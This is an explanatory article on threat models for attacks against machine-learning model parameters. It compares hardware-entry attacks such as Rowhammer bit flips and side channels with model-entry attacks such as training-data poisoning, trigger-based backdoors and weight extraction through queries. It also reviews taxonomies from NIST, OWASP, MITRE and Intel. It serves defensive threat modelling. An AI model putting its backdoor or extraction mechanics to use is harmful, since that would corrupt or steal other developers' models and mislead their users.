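# Attacks on machine learning model parameters, classified by entry point: the processing hardware and the model itself

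## Model parameters, attack surfaces and threat models

A machine learning model turns an input, such as an email or a photograph, into an output, such as a label or a paragraph of text. The output depends on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers the model learns from examples during training and uses in every calculation afterwards. Changing the parameters changes the model's behaviour, and someone who copies them has, for most purposes, taken the model. Attackers can try to do either through the hardware that runs the model, such as its memory chips, or through the model itself, using its training data, the file that holds its weights, or the interface through which people use it. The route affects which defences work. For example, encrypting a server's memory does not protect against bad training data.

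### What a parameter does

Take a spam filter that consists of a single artificial neuron with two inputs. The first input, x₁, is the number of links in a message. The second, x₂, is the number of emails the recipient has sent to that sender before. The neuron computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and the filter blocks the message if the score is above zero. It has three parameters: the weights w₁ and w₂, and a constant b, called the bias, that shifts the score up or down. Suppose training settled on w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.25 and b = −0.4. A message with three links, from someone the recipient has written to twice, gets

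0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.6

and the filter blocks it. Now somebody lowers w₁ from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves everything else alone. The same message gets

0.25 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 − 0.4 = −0.15

and lands in the inbox. The damage goes beyond that one message, since every email with a link in it now scores lower than it should.

Large models do the same kind of arithmetic in bulk, by multiplying big tables of numbers. The largest have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. Changing one weight among a trillion will usually matter less than it does in this toy filter.

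### From training to the processor

During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, so it needs to read and write every parameter. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Intel, lists training as the stage that requires write access to the parameters, and deployment as a stage that needs only read access. People who supply the training data normally have no access to the weights, though their data shapes them. Federated learning is a partial exception, because many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, which combines them.

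When training ends, the program saves the weights to a file. One common format is *safetensors*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A safetensors file begins with a short header that gives the name, number type and shape of each block of parameters, and the rest of the file contains the parameter values. As the PyTorch project points out, loading such a file cannot run code, whereas loading a file in the older pickle format can. But the format does not check the parameter values, so a file with an altered weight is still valid.

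Ordinary permissions determine who can read or write that file. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) express these permissions as a function that takes an asset and a user or program and returns none, read or write. In practice, those with write access include the team that deploys the model and the storage administrators. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can read them, but only the developer and the site hosting the download should have write access.

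To run a model, a serving program on the central processor (CPU) copies the model file from disk into main memory. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which this program handles the weights in unencrypted form and launches work on the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. The operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, can also read the weights, although neither needs to. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of a commercial encrypted-hosting service, states that without special protection the company that owns the machines "can read anything in host memory". A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides that protection by using hardware to isolate a region that even the operating system should be unable to read.

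The weights move from main memory over a data connection, or bus, into the GPU's own memory. The serving program and the GPU's driver load them, and the programs running on the GPU read them. User prompts and intermediate results pass through the same memory, which is why Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that protecting only the CPU is not enough. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode that extends the isolated region to the whole chip and its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are concerned about the transfer itself and about the GPU's debugging and measuring features, which could let an attacker bypass the isolation.

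*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a study of hardware faults in language models and robots, describes the last and shortest step. For every request, the processor reads in the weights of one layer of the network, computes with them, writes the intermediate results to memory and moves on to the next layer. Only this calculation needs to read the weights, and nothing should write to them. Here too the hardware must hold the weights unencrypted, even if the operator encrypts the file and the bus. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size.

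Deployed weights are "read-only" in the sense that the serving program only reads them. The memory cells that hold them remain writable, and a fault in those cells bypasses permission checks.

### Assets, threat models and attack surfaces

Security engineers call anything worth protecting an asset. The *asset* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both tangible things, such as hardware, and intangible ones, such as data. Parameters are intangible but are always stored on hardware. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) accordingly puts models and their parameters on a "data" layer and servers on a separate "system" layer. An attack can start on one layer and cause harm on the other.

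Parameters concentrate an unusual amount of value, because someone who steals them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. In a study of how to protect the weights of the most advanced models, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. The estimate it used for running such a model was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

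Security engineers usually classify harms by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Theft violates confidentiality. NIST's *information security* entry defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see something, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks confidentiality as able to read the asset in some way, and one who breaks integrity as able to write to it in some way. RAND's study deals only with theft, so following its advice does not show that a developer's weights are safe from tampering. Once a developer has published a model, its confidentiality no longer needs protecting, but users still need to know that their copies are genuine.

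A threat model sets out what someone is protecting, from whom, and against which routes of attack. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2016 paper, states that a system's security has meaning only relative to the goals and capabilities of the adversaries it is designed to resist. For example, the weights on a server might be safe from a customer who rents time on it but not from a technician who can open the case.

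NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For model parameters, the attack surface includes the sources of training data, the weight file, the query interface, the memory, the buses and the processor's power draw. An entry point is the part of this surface through which a given attack first reaches the parameters. An attacker who tricks an employee out of a password and then swaps the weight file has used two weaknesses, but only the file is the entry point.

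### Where the attacker enters, and what the attacker gains

Attacks on model parameters differ in where the attacker enters and what the attacker gains. An attacker who enters through the hardware reaches the parameters through the machine's memory, processor, buses or physical emissions. An attacker who enters through the model reaches them through the training data, the weight file or the query interface. Either entry point can let the attacker read the parameters or change them, so there are four combinations.

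| | Reading parameters | Changing parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware entry** | Recording the weights as they cross an unencrypted bus to the GPU | Flipping stored bits of the weights in memory by accessing nearby rows again and again (Rowhammer) |
| **Model entry** | Asking the model many questions and working out its parameters, or a close copy, from the answers | Slipping misleading examples into the training data, so that training arrives at different weights |

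The bus example comes from the survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) and assumes an attacker with physical access to the GPU. An attacker can read parameters through queries without that access. If the spam filter reports its score, three queries are enough to recover the whole model. A message with no links from a stranger scores −0.4, which is b. The same message with one link scores 0.1, so w₁ is 0.5. A message with no links from someone the recipient has written to once scores −0.65, so w₂ is −0.25. Real models have many layers and usually reveal much less than a raw score, so an attacker may have to settle for an approximation.

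Poisoning, or tampering with training data, can also work when the attacker has limited control and knowledge of the data. In an example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, the attacker controls one of two data sources, cannot see the other, and must make every alteration subtle enough to pass manual inspection. The attacker can still influence the weights by adding malicious examples to the combined dataset.

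Availability has no separate column. Some attacks on availability change the parameters, for example by scrambling the weights until the model is useless. Others, such as sending requests that tie up the server, block access to the model but leave its parameters secret and intact. Operating systems, drivers and firmware also do not fit neatly into the rows, since they are neither the physical machine nor the model. Yet an attacker who controls the operating system can often copy or edit the weights directly in main memory.

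### How long a change lasts

A change to the weight file persists across restarts and affects every server that later loads the file. A change to the copy in memory is transient, lasting only until the server reloads the model from the unchanged file on disk.

A transient fault in the weights can last a long time. Programs typically load the weights once, when they start, so a server that runs for a month without a restart can carry a corrupted weight for a month. The experiments in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reflect this. They kept each weight fault in place for all the test images, but treated faults in intermediate results as temporary, because each new image overwrites them. An error in the arithmetic itself is even briefer. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of silent computing errors during training, notes that such an error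 affects only the current calculation and that the corrupted value does not remain for the next one.

The vocabulary varies between papers. Horvath and colleagues call a fault "persistent" if it lasts until the next reload or reset, and "transient" if it lasts for a single request, although neither kind alters the file on disk.

A defender can detect an altered model file by comparing it with a trusted checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, but this check misses changes made only to the copy in memory. Storage systems commonly use error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal or repair accidental damage. *TrainSDC* gives this as a reason why lasting storage faults are easier to detect than passing errors in computation. These codes do not help against an attacker who saves a new file in the ordinary way, because the storage system computes new codes for the new contents.

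In deployment, the serving program reads the weights but does not write them back, which limits how far a change in memory can spread. During training, however, the program keeps writing new weights based on the old ones, so a value corrupted in memory can reach the saved file and persist there.

### Inputs that fool an unchanged model

Not every successful attack on a model is an attack on its parameters. An adversarial input is one that somebody has crafted so that the model gets it wrong. In the spam example, a sender whose three-link message keeps bouncing could cut it down to one link:

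0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 − 0.4 = −0.4

The filter delivers the trimmed email, but all three parameters are unchanged, and the original message would still score 0.6 and be kept out. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) likewise distinguishes attacks that try to fool a model in use from attacks during training, which can corrupt it. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) also lists control over the model's parameters and control over its test inputs as separate capabilities. A prompt that gets a language model to break its safety rules is the same kind of attack as the trimmed email. Reloading a clean copy of the weights would repair the filter whose w₁ somebody had lowered, but it would not stop the trimmed email from getting through.

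The distinction between fooling a model and altering it depends on a narrow definition of "parameters". RAND uses the word for a model's learned numbers, its weights and biases. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also count activations, the intermediate values that a model computes for each input, as model parameters. Under that wider definition, every input changes the parameters, even a harmless one, so fooling a model would also count as altering it.

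Inputs can still play a part in attacks on the weights. The three questions to the spam filter were ordinary inputs, and they compromised its confidentiality but not its integrity. If a company collects its users' messages and later trains on them, a message first sent as an input can poison the next version of the model. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the standard version, the attacker first poisons the training data, which changes the parameters, and later sends an input containing the trigger, which activates the hidden behaviour without changing the parameters again.

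## How published threat models classify attacks on parameters

Suppose two attackers want the spam filter to let through more link-filled emails. The first flips a single bit in the memory of the server that runs the filter, which in the usual number formats is enough to change w₁ from 0.5 to 0.125. The second adds link-filled emails labeled "legitimate" to the training set until training sets w₁ to 0.125 and leaves the other two parameters unchanged. Both filters now have the same weights, so they make the same mistakes. Reloading the file repairs the first filter, but the second filter's file also contains the bad weight, so its owner has to find the bad emails and train again.

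A threat model for parameters needs to cover each of these attacks, but published schemes classify them differently. *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) follows data through a machine learning system and examines where someone could interfere with it. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge". *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) gives organisations a way to score their own defences. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani) adapts STRIDE, a Microsoft method for finding threats to ordinary software, which is named after spoofing, tampering, repudiation (deleting the record of an action in order to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

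Two more schemes come from reference works that their publishers keep revising. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy. The *AI Exchange* is a free guide written by volunteers for OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Bit flip in a running model's memory | Poisoned training set |
|---|---|---|---|
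| Papernot and colleagues | Phase of the system's life, then the attacker's goal | No clear place | Training-phase attack on integrity |
| Breier and colleagues | Part of the system under attack and, separately, the method | Execution-environment attack by a hardware method | Data attack by a software method |
| Mauri and Damiani | Asset, then the security property it loses | Tampering with model parameters | Tampering with labelled data |
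| Vassilev and colleagues | Stage, goal, capability and knowledge | No clear place; attacks on the platform belong to conventional cybersecurity | Data poisoning at the training stage |
| OWASP | When the attacker acts, and whether by using the model | Direct runtime model poisoning | Data poisoning, a development-time threat |

Most of the entries for the bit flip are inferences from a scheme's definitions, not examples its authors give.

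### Sorting by stage

Papernot and colleagues describe a working machine learning system as a pipeline. A sensor or database supplies the input, software turns it into features, the model computes an output, and another system acts on it. In a self-driving car, the input might be a camera image, the features its pixels, the output the label "stop sign", and the system that acts on it the brakes. An attacker can interfere with the data, corrupt the model, or tamper with the output. During training, an attacker can also add examples, change existing ones, or alter the learning algorithm, which Papernot and colleagues call logic corruption.

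The poisoned emails fit this scheme, but the flipped bit does not, because the paper assumes that attackers at inference time, when the trained model is in use, may know the parameters but cannot change them. Its general description of the pipeline mentions corrupting the model, but its account of inference attacks excludes this. The assumption is convenient for researchers studying how inputs affect a fixed model, but it excludes a problem faced by an operator whose server has faulty memory.

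On the training side, sorting by phase allows some precise statements about how much power an attacker has. Papernot and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and colleagues about an adversary who can modify a fraction β of a large training set. Whatever the learning algorithm, keeping the error down to ε requires

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For a model that must be 90% accurate, ε is 0.1, so the adversary must control no more than 0.1/1.1 of the data, or about 9%. Bit flips have no comparably simple threshold because their effect depends largely on which bit is flipped. If w₁ is 0.5, stored as a 32-bit number, flipping its last bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth.

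NIST's taxonomy, published nine years later, has a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues list two ways an attacker can make a predictive model misbehave in a chosen way: poisoning it during training, or feeding it misleading inputs after deployment. They treat model poisoning, in which the attacker modifies the trained model directly, as a training-stage attack, although that definition seems to cover a flipped bit. The cases they discuss are participants in federated learning who send malicious updates, attackers who retrain a model to give it a backdoor, and suppliers who ship a poisoned model. They also state that attacks on the platforms that run AI systems fall within traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

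That boundary is not strict. In their discussion of model extraction, Vassilev and colleagues mention that Rakin and colleagues used Rowhammer to help recover a neural network's parameters. The taxonomy therefore includes Rowhammer as a way to copy weights, but its discussion of poisoning predictive models has no matching entry for using it to change them. Because the taxonomy sorts attacks by goal, the same memory fault can belong in different sections, or in none, depending on what the attacker does with it.

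OWASP also classifies threats by when they occur, but more successfully. Its *AI Security Overview* distinguishes threats during development, threats from people who use the model by giving it inputs, and all other threats to the running system. Data poisoning is a development threat. A flipped bit falls under direct runtime model poisoning, an entry in OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* that covers altering the parameters within a live system. The definition does not depend on how the attacker gets in, so it would include changes made through either a memory fault or a stolen administrator password.

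The defences listed under that entry are less suited to a memory fault. OWASP recommends access control, checksums and encryption for stored parameters, and adds that a trusted execution environment can help. Except for the trusted execution environment, these defences mainly protect the file, not the copy in memory.

OWASP and NIST also use the word "poisoning" differently. OWASP includes changes to the weights of a deployed model, while NIST limits the term to attacks during training or through the supply chain. A vendor who promises protection against model poisoning could mean either.

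MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue, last revised in 2026, of attacks on AI systems, instead groups techniques by tactic, meaning what the adversary is trying to achieve at a given step. One tactic, AI Model Access, covers attempts to gain some level of access to a model. Such a heading is useful for describing an intrusion as it unfolds, but a defender cannot tell from it alone whether the intruder came through the query interface or the memory.

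### Sorting by what the attacker damages

Mauri and Damiani start from the assets and ask how each one can fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that violation. A set of labelled data, for instance, fails when somebody deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. That violates integrity, so the matching threat is tampering.

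They tried the method on a real system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company. Their list of its assets includes the training data stream and the model's parameters as separate entries, with tampering as a threat to both. A bit flip and a poisoned dataset are therefore the same threat to different assets, which is correct and lets the method cover both attacks. For the parameters, the list includes integrity and non-repudiation but not confidentiality, so it leaves out theft of the weights. A company that had spent millions on training would presumably add confidentiality.

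The attacker's route comes in only at a later step, when Mauri and Damiani draw a tree of the ways someone could tamper with the training data. One branch is injecting false sensor readings, and another is flipping the labels on genuine ones. Devices at the power stations sign the readings they collect, so the analyst can rule out the first branch. The second remains because the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the devices' signatures do not cover them. The term "tampering" alone would not have distinguished the two. An analyst could draw a similar tree for the parameters, with one branch for an altered weight file and another for a flipped bit, and would again find that a defence against one does not protect against the other.

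Breier and colleagues come closest to separating the poisoned emails from the flipped bit at the outset, because they classify attacks by both target and method, and these two differ in both. The target can be data, the model or the execution environment, meaning the software or hardware in which the model runs. They give tampering with the storage that holds the model as an example of an attack on the execution environment. The method can be a software attack, which works through altered data, malicious queries or software-level leaks; a hardware attack, which exploits the physical characteristics of the device; or a physical or sensor attack, such as holding a photograph in front of a camera.

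Having a category for hardware attacks did not lead to a defence against them, however. The framework asks an organisation to rate how well it has implemented a list of safeguards, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The protection score for an asset is a weighted sum,

P = W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + WₙSₙ

where each S is a rating and the weights W add up to 1. These weights express how much each safeguard matters to the asset and have nothing to do with the weights of a model. If every rating is 1, the score is 1.

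For the execution environment, Breier and colleagues list seven safeguards: patching, software integrity checks, supply chain security, backups, maintenance, network monitoring, and validation of the system where it is deployed. None of them checks for memory faults. The formula has no term for a safeguard missing from the list, so an organisation can get full marks while running its models on memory that any program can corrupt. Elsewhere, the framework gives points for running several models and taking a majority vote, which might incidentally protect against a flipped bit in one model.

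### What "hardware" refers to

People who call something a hardware attack may mean that the attacker has physical access to the machine, that the attack relies on a physical effect, or that it alters something in a physical component. Often all three are true, as when someone aims a laser at a chip to corrupt the data it stores, but an attack can also fit only one or two of these meanings.

| Attack | Attacker's foothold | Method | What the attack alters |
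|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming a laser at a memory chip | Physical access to the machine | Physical fault | Weights in memory |
| Running a Rowhammer program on a shared server | An ordinary user account | Physical fault | Weights in memory |
| Editing the weights as the server's administrator | An administrator account | Ordinary write through the operating system | Weights in memory |
| Swapping in a disk with a doctored weight file | Physical access to the machine | Ordinary loading of a file | The weight file |

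The name could arguably apply to each of these, but the second and the fourth differ in every column. The fourth would work even on the best memory chips on the market. The server could detect it by checking a signature on the weight file when it loads the model, but this would not help against the second.

Breier and colleagues use more than one of these meanings within a few lines. They define a hardware attack by its method, as one that exploits the physical characteristics of the device, and then describe the attacker by foothold, as someone who can reach that device. The Rowhammer program fits their definition of the attack but not their description of the attacker. In their other classification, "hardware" is a part of the execution environment that an attacker can target.

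Tampering at the factory is hard to classify for a different reason. Someone who hides a malicious circuit in a chip during design or manufacture has had access to hardware, but perhaps never to the machine in which the chip is installed. Guarding the data centre would not prevent this kind of attack.

### What "the model" refers to

"Attacking the model" is also unclear. Breier and colleagues use the category mostly for attempts to get information, such as inferring features of the inputs, testing whether a particular record was in the training data, and stealing the model by querying it and training a copy on its answers. They put corrupting the stored model under the execution environment, though many people would consider it the most obvious attack on a model.

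OWASP's *AI Exchange* uses "broad model poisoning" as a heading in its contents for a group of attacks that includes poisoning the data, altering the model in the development environment, and obtaining a model that someone has already poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, treat data poisoning and model poisoning as separate classes, and the second requires control over the model and its parameters.

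So the phrase can refer to the data that shapes the parameters, the file that contains them, or the interface that exposes their effects. The owner of the spam filter would need to inspect the training emails to protect the data, and verify a signature on the weights to protect the file. To protect the interface, the owner might limit how many queries a customer can send or stop reporting exact scores. A firm that says it has secured "the model" may have protected only one of the three.

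OWASP separates stealing parameters through normal queries to the model from what it calls a direct runtime model leak, in which an attacker breaks into the live system and takes them. Hardware side channels belong to the second category, although an attacker who measures response times or power consumption may not break into anything. OWASP notes that such measurements may reveal only some details of a model, such as its structure or particular parameter values.

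### Do hardware attacks need physical access?

Breier and colleagues write that hardware attacks rest on "stronger assumptions" about the attacker, who must have physical access to the device. If that were right, an operator with a locked server room could set hardware attacks aside and concentrate on attacks through data and queries.

This is right about some of the work Vassilev and colleagues considered. As an example of a side-channel attack, they describe how Batina and colleagues recovered a neural network's parameters from electromagnetic emissions. Recording a processor's emissions requires equipment close to it, so restricting physical access is a reasonable defence.

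Rowhammer does not fit the framework, although computer scientists had known about it since 2014, six years before the framework appeared. The attacker's program only needs to read memory that it has permission to read. The reads cause faults in nearby rows, which can belong to another program, and the permission system does not detect a write. Researchers later triggered Rowhammer from a script in a web page, and more recently in the memory of GPUs. The attacker does not need physical access to the machine and might be a customer renting space on a server in another country.

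Some side-channel attacks require neither physical proximity nor measuring instruments. On some Intel processors, the matrix unit's timing depends on the values it handles, so an unprivileged program on the same machine can infer which of a neural network's weights are zero. This reveals much less than the full set of parameters.

"Stronger" describes a Rowhammer attacker better than "physical" does. The attacker needs more than the ability to send queries to a model. Their code has to run on the machine that holds the weights, the memory has to be susceptible, and their data has to sit close enough to the victim's in that memory. On a server that runs nobody else's code, the first requirement may be enough to prevent the attack. But these requirements concern shared computing, so the people to worry about are other tenants rather than people with physical access to the machine.

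The assumption also affects how an operator would read the framework's scores. For the safeguard concerning where the model runs, Breier and colleagues give the top rating to in-house deployment, which they describe as offering "full security guarantees", and the lowest to deployment by a third party. That ranking makes sense against an attacker who needs physical access to the hardware, such as one using a laser. Against Rowhammer, in-house deployment helps only if it keeps untrusted code off the machine. A company's own server, open to hundreds of employees and whatever software they install, could be more exposed than a rented machine with a single tenant. The ranking also offers little reassurance to the maker of a camera or a phone, since the buyer takes the device home.

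### Working definitions

The entry point is meant to identify where a defence could keep an attacker from reaching the parameters. The foothold, the method and the damaged component are also worth recording, but none of them alone identifies that place. An attack has a hardware entry if it first reaches the parameters through the processing hardware, and a model entry if it first reaches them through the training data, the weight file or the query interface.

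By this test, the laser and the Rowhammer program both have a hardware entry, even though only the laser attacker has handled the machine. The person who opens a server and swaps the disk has a model entry, because the altered file changes the weights. This classification helps because the right remedy is to verify the file. The access an attacker needs has to be stated separately, whether it is handling the machine, running code on it, or only sending it requests.

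An attack is classified by where it first reaches the parameters, which may differ from where it first reaches the system. For example, a prompt to a chatbot could exploit a bug in a software library and make the server access the same part of memory repeatedly, flipping bits in the weights stored next to it through Rowhammer. The attack arrives through the query interface, but it is a hardware entry because the memory fault alters the weights, while the chatbot's answers reveal nothing about them. Fixing the library would still stop the attack, and filtering prompts might too. To describe the whole chain, an analyst would probably want both ATLAS and ATT&CK, the older catalogue of conventional intrusion techniques on which ATLAS is modelled.

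Some attacks are hard to classify as entering through either the hardware or the model. For example, an administrator who edits weights in memory uses neither a physical fault nor the model's data, file or interface, and the operating system works as designed throughout. If this counted as a hardware entry because the weights were in memory, so would almost any intrusion into a running server. Host software, the layer that includes the operating system and drivers, therefore needs its own category.

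Training code is another gap. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates the randomness in dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The resulting model performs worse on classes the attacker chooses. Inspecting the data would not reveal the attack, because every training example is genuine. The program also saves the file in the normal way, so a signature made after training would certify the damaged weights.

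Attacks through federated learning share features with attacks through data and attacks through the model file. A participant's update arrives during training, as data does, but it consists of changes to the weights. Defenders usually cannot screen the participants' examples, because federated learning is meant to keep them private. Vassilev and colleagues report that most defences instead try to identify and exclude malicious updates, but that a determined adversary can craft updates to get past these checks.

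## Intel's method for tracing attacks to AI assets

Knowing an attack's entry point helps a defender decide where to block it. To judge the possible harm, the defender also needs to know what the attacker can do to the parameters after getting in. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel propose a method for working this out. They call it asset-centric because the analyst starts with the things worth protecting, such as the weights, and considers what an attacker could do to each.

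The method is partly meant to help specialists work together. A hardware engineer may find a flaw in a memory chip without knowing what it could do to a neural network, while a machine learning researcher may know many ways to corrupt a network but nothing about memory chips. If both describe what they find as capabilities over the same short list of assets, they can combine the findings without learning each other's field.

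### Assets and capabilities

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort the valuable parts of an AI system into eight types. The spam filter has all of them:

| Asset type | Example in the spam filter |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The number of links in a message and of earlier emails to its sender |
| Outputs | The decision to block or deliver the message |
| Output details or explanations | The score behind the decision, such as 0.6 |
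| Dataset | The labelled emails used for training |
| Model parameters | w₁, w₂ and b |
| Hyperparameters | Settings people choose before training, such as how far to adjust the weights after each error |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The largest share of legitimate email the filter may block |
| Validation or monitoring results | The share it actually blocks |

The model parameters type also includes the updates that participants in federated learning send. These updates are hard to classify by entry point, but in Intel's method the analyst can just record that a participant can add to the parameters.

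Some assets are valuable only because they protect others. In the paper's example, a thief who wants encrypted personal data needs to read both the data and the key. The same is true of an encrypted weight file, so a defender who lists the weights as an asset should also list their key.

A capability is a specific degree of control over an asset, or of visibility into it. Control affects integrity or availability, and visibility affects confidentiality. The scale runs from making arbitrary changes to merely monitoring how the asset is used. Applied to weights, the capabilities include these:

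| Capability | Example with weights |
|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | An intruder with an administrator account sets any weight to any value |
| Make limited changes | A supplier alters a few weights, slightly enough to pass the customer's tests |
| Contribute | A participant in federated learning sends updates but cannot edit anyone else's |
| Influence | A spammer gets mislabelled emails into the training set, which shifts w₁ |
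| Read | A storage administrator copies the weight file |
| Indirectly inspect | A customer works out the weights from the filter's scores |
| Monitor use | Another program on the server detects when the filter is using its weights, but not their values |

Strong capabilities imply weaker ones. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes can also make limited ones, and one who can read the weights doesn't need to infer them from scores. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also assume that an attacker who can alter existing training examples can read them. An attacker who can contribute new examples can't necessarily read or alter existing ones, because they may never see the rest of the dataset.

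Inferring that an attacker who can change an asset can also read it is less safe for weights than for training data. A Rowhammer attacker can flip a bit in a neighbouring program's memory without seeing what was stored there. An analyst who applied the rule for training data would wrongly conclude that this attacker had stolen a copy of the model. Being able to read weights also doesn't imply being able to change them, for example when the weights are published.

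### Building the two lists

The method has two phases, each of which produces a list. The first list, which the paper calls the adversary footprint, records every capability an attacker might gain over every asset. For the parts of the system they built or run, defenders go through each stage of the system's life, from data collection to deployment, and look for vulnerabilities that affect each asset. They then note what each vulnerability would let an attacker do. Much of this information can come from security reviews they have already done.

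Most products also contain parts from elsewhere, such as a pre-trained model whose maker does not disclose how it was trained. Defenders cannot search the maker's systems for vulnerabilities, so they write down assumptions in the same format and justify each one. They might trust a large AI company more than an anonymous account on a model-sharing site, or trust a model more because many people have used and studied it. These justifications are fairly weak, because few people who download a popular model are likely to examine its weights, and a maker's good reputation does not protect a copy that somebody alters on its way to the customer. The paper also recommends keeping records of where the model came from and who handled it, which would be better evidence.

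The assumptions concern how the component was made, so analysts can reuse them for another product that uses the same component. Their security implications can still differ a lot between products. For example, a language model that someone has tampered with is a bigger problem in a medical device than in a game.

The second list is a knowledge base of known attacks, each broken down into the minimum capabilities it needs. The last step is to compare the lists. If F is the footprint and R(t) is the set of requirements for an attack t, then

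t is in scope if, for every r in R(t), some c in F satisfies r

An attack with one unmet requirement is out of scope, and the defenders record why.

Suppose an email company downloads its spam filter from a supplier and runs it on a rented server. The company notes that other customers of the server might be able to flip bits in the weights, and that anyone can send the filter an email. It also assumes that outsiders could have added emails to the supplier's training set. An attack that requires contributing training data and choosing an input is therefore in scope, while one that requires reading the weight file is out of scope unless someone finds a way to read it.

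The formula does not check whether the same attacker has all the capabilities an attack requires. For example, one customer of the server might be able to flip bits in the weights, while an employee with no access to the server's memory can read the weight file. An attack that requires both capabilities would count as in scope even if the two people are not working together. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise defenders to consider attackers with different levels of access separately, which would solve this problem, but the comparison step in their algorithm does not enforce that separation. The formula also does not check whether the attacker has the capabilities at the same time, even though a bit flip may be gone after the next restart.

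### A memory fault and a backdoor

In one of the paper's examples, a hardware security expert finds that an attacker could inject a fault into a running system, and reports this as the ability to "perform transient writes to model weights, during inference". The expert does not need to know how the fault would affect the model. The knowledge base links that ability to attacks such as evasion, in which the deployed model misclassifies something to the attacker's advantage. An AI security expert can work out the consequences from the same report without knowing how the fault arises.

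This is useful, but the hardware expert's report leaves out important details. A bit flip counts as a transient write whether it cuts w₁ from 0.5 to 0.125 or barely changes it. The AI expert would need to know how many bits the attacker can flip, whether they can choose which ones, and how often the server reloads the model. The method lets analysts attach constraints to a capability, so the hardware expert could include these details if asked.

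The backdoor example works in the other direction, from a known attack to the capabilities it needs. An attacker wants to get forbidden advertisements past an automated filter. They add a trigger, such as visual noise too faint for people to see, to training images labelled "benign", and later put the same trigger on a forbidden advertisement. The attack has two requirements, and neither is enough without the other:

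| | Fault in the weights | Backdoor in the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the analysis | A vulnerability | A known attack |
| Capabilities involved | Transient write to the weights | Contribute to the training dataset, and make limited changes to inputs |
| Entry point to the parameters | Hardware | Model |
| What would stop it | Preventing or correcting the fault | Keeping out the bad data, or refusing the attacker's advertisements |

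An attacker who has poisoned the training data but cannot afford to buy advertising space has a backdoor and no way to use it.

To find the minimum access to the data that an attacker needs, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues compare four ways of tampering with it. An attacker could add the trigger to images in a public dataset and get the victim to use it, alter images while the victim collects or stores them, alter them just before the training program reads them, or submit new images that look harmless. Submitting new images requires the least access, because the attacker never sees or changes anyone else's data, so the minimum requirement is "contribute". If the knowledge base listed "make limited changes" instead, a company whose only exposure was a public upload form would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

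The third way requires access inside the training system, for example through a compromised library that crops and rotates images during training. The changes are temporary, yet the paper ranks this capability above permanent changes to stored data. Stored images have to look normal in case someone inspects them. Nobody normally inspects the cropped and rotated versions, because saving them would require a new copy of the dataset for every training pass, so the attacker can change them freely. Changing weights in memory has a similar advantage over changing the weight file, because a checksum on the file will not detect it.

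The example also shows that a knowledge base entry can be too narrow. Someone who can write directly to a model's weights may be able to install a backdoor without touching the training data, and the paper lists direct compromise of the model as a way to teach it false features. If the only entry for backdoors requires access to the dataset, the comparison will mark that attacker as out of scope. Attacks through the hardware and through the model need separate entries, even though the resulting behaviour could be the same.

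Defenders can guard against a vulnerability without fixing it where it arises. Instead of retraining a backdoored model at great expense, they might check its outputs against a second model or, in a self-driving car, against a laser distance sensor. Such a check could also catch errors from a flipped bit, as long as the fault does not affect the second model or sensor.

### The Enterprise RAG case study

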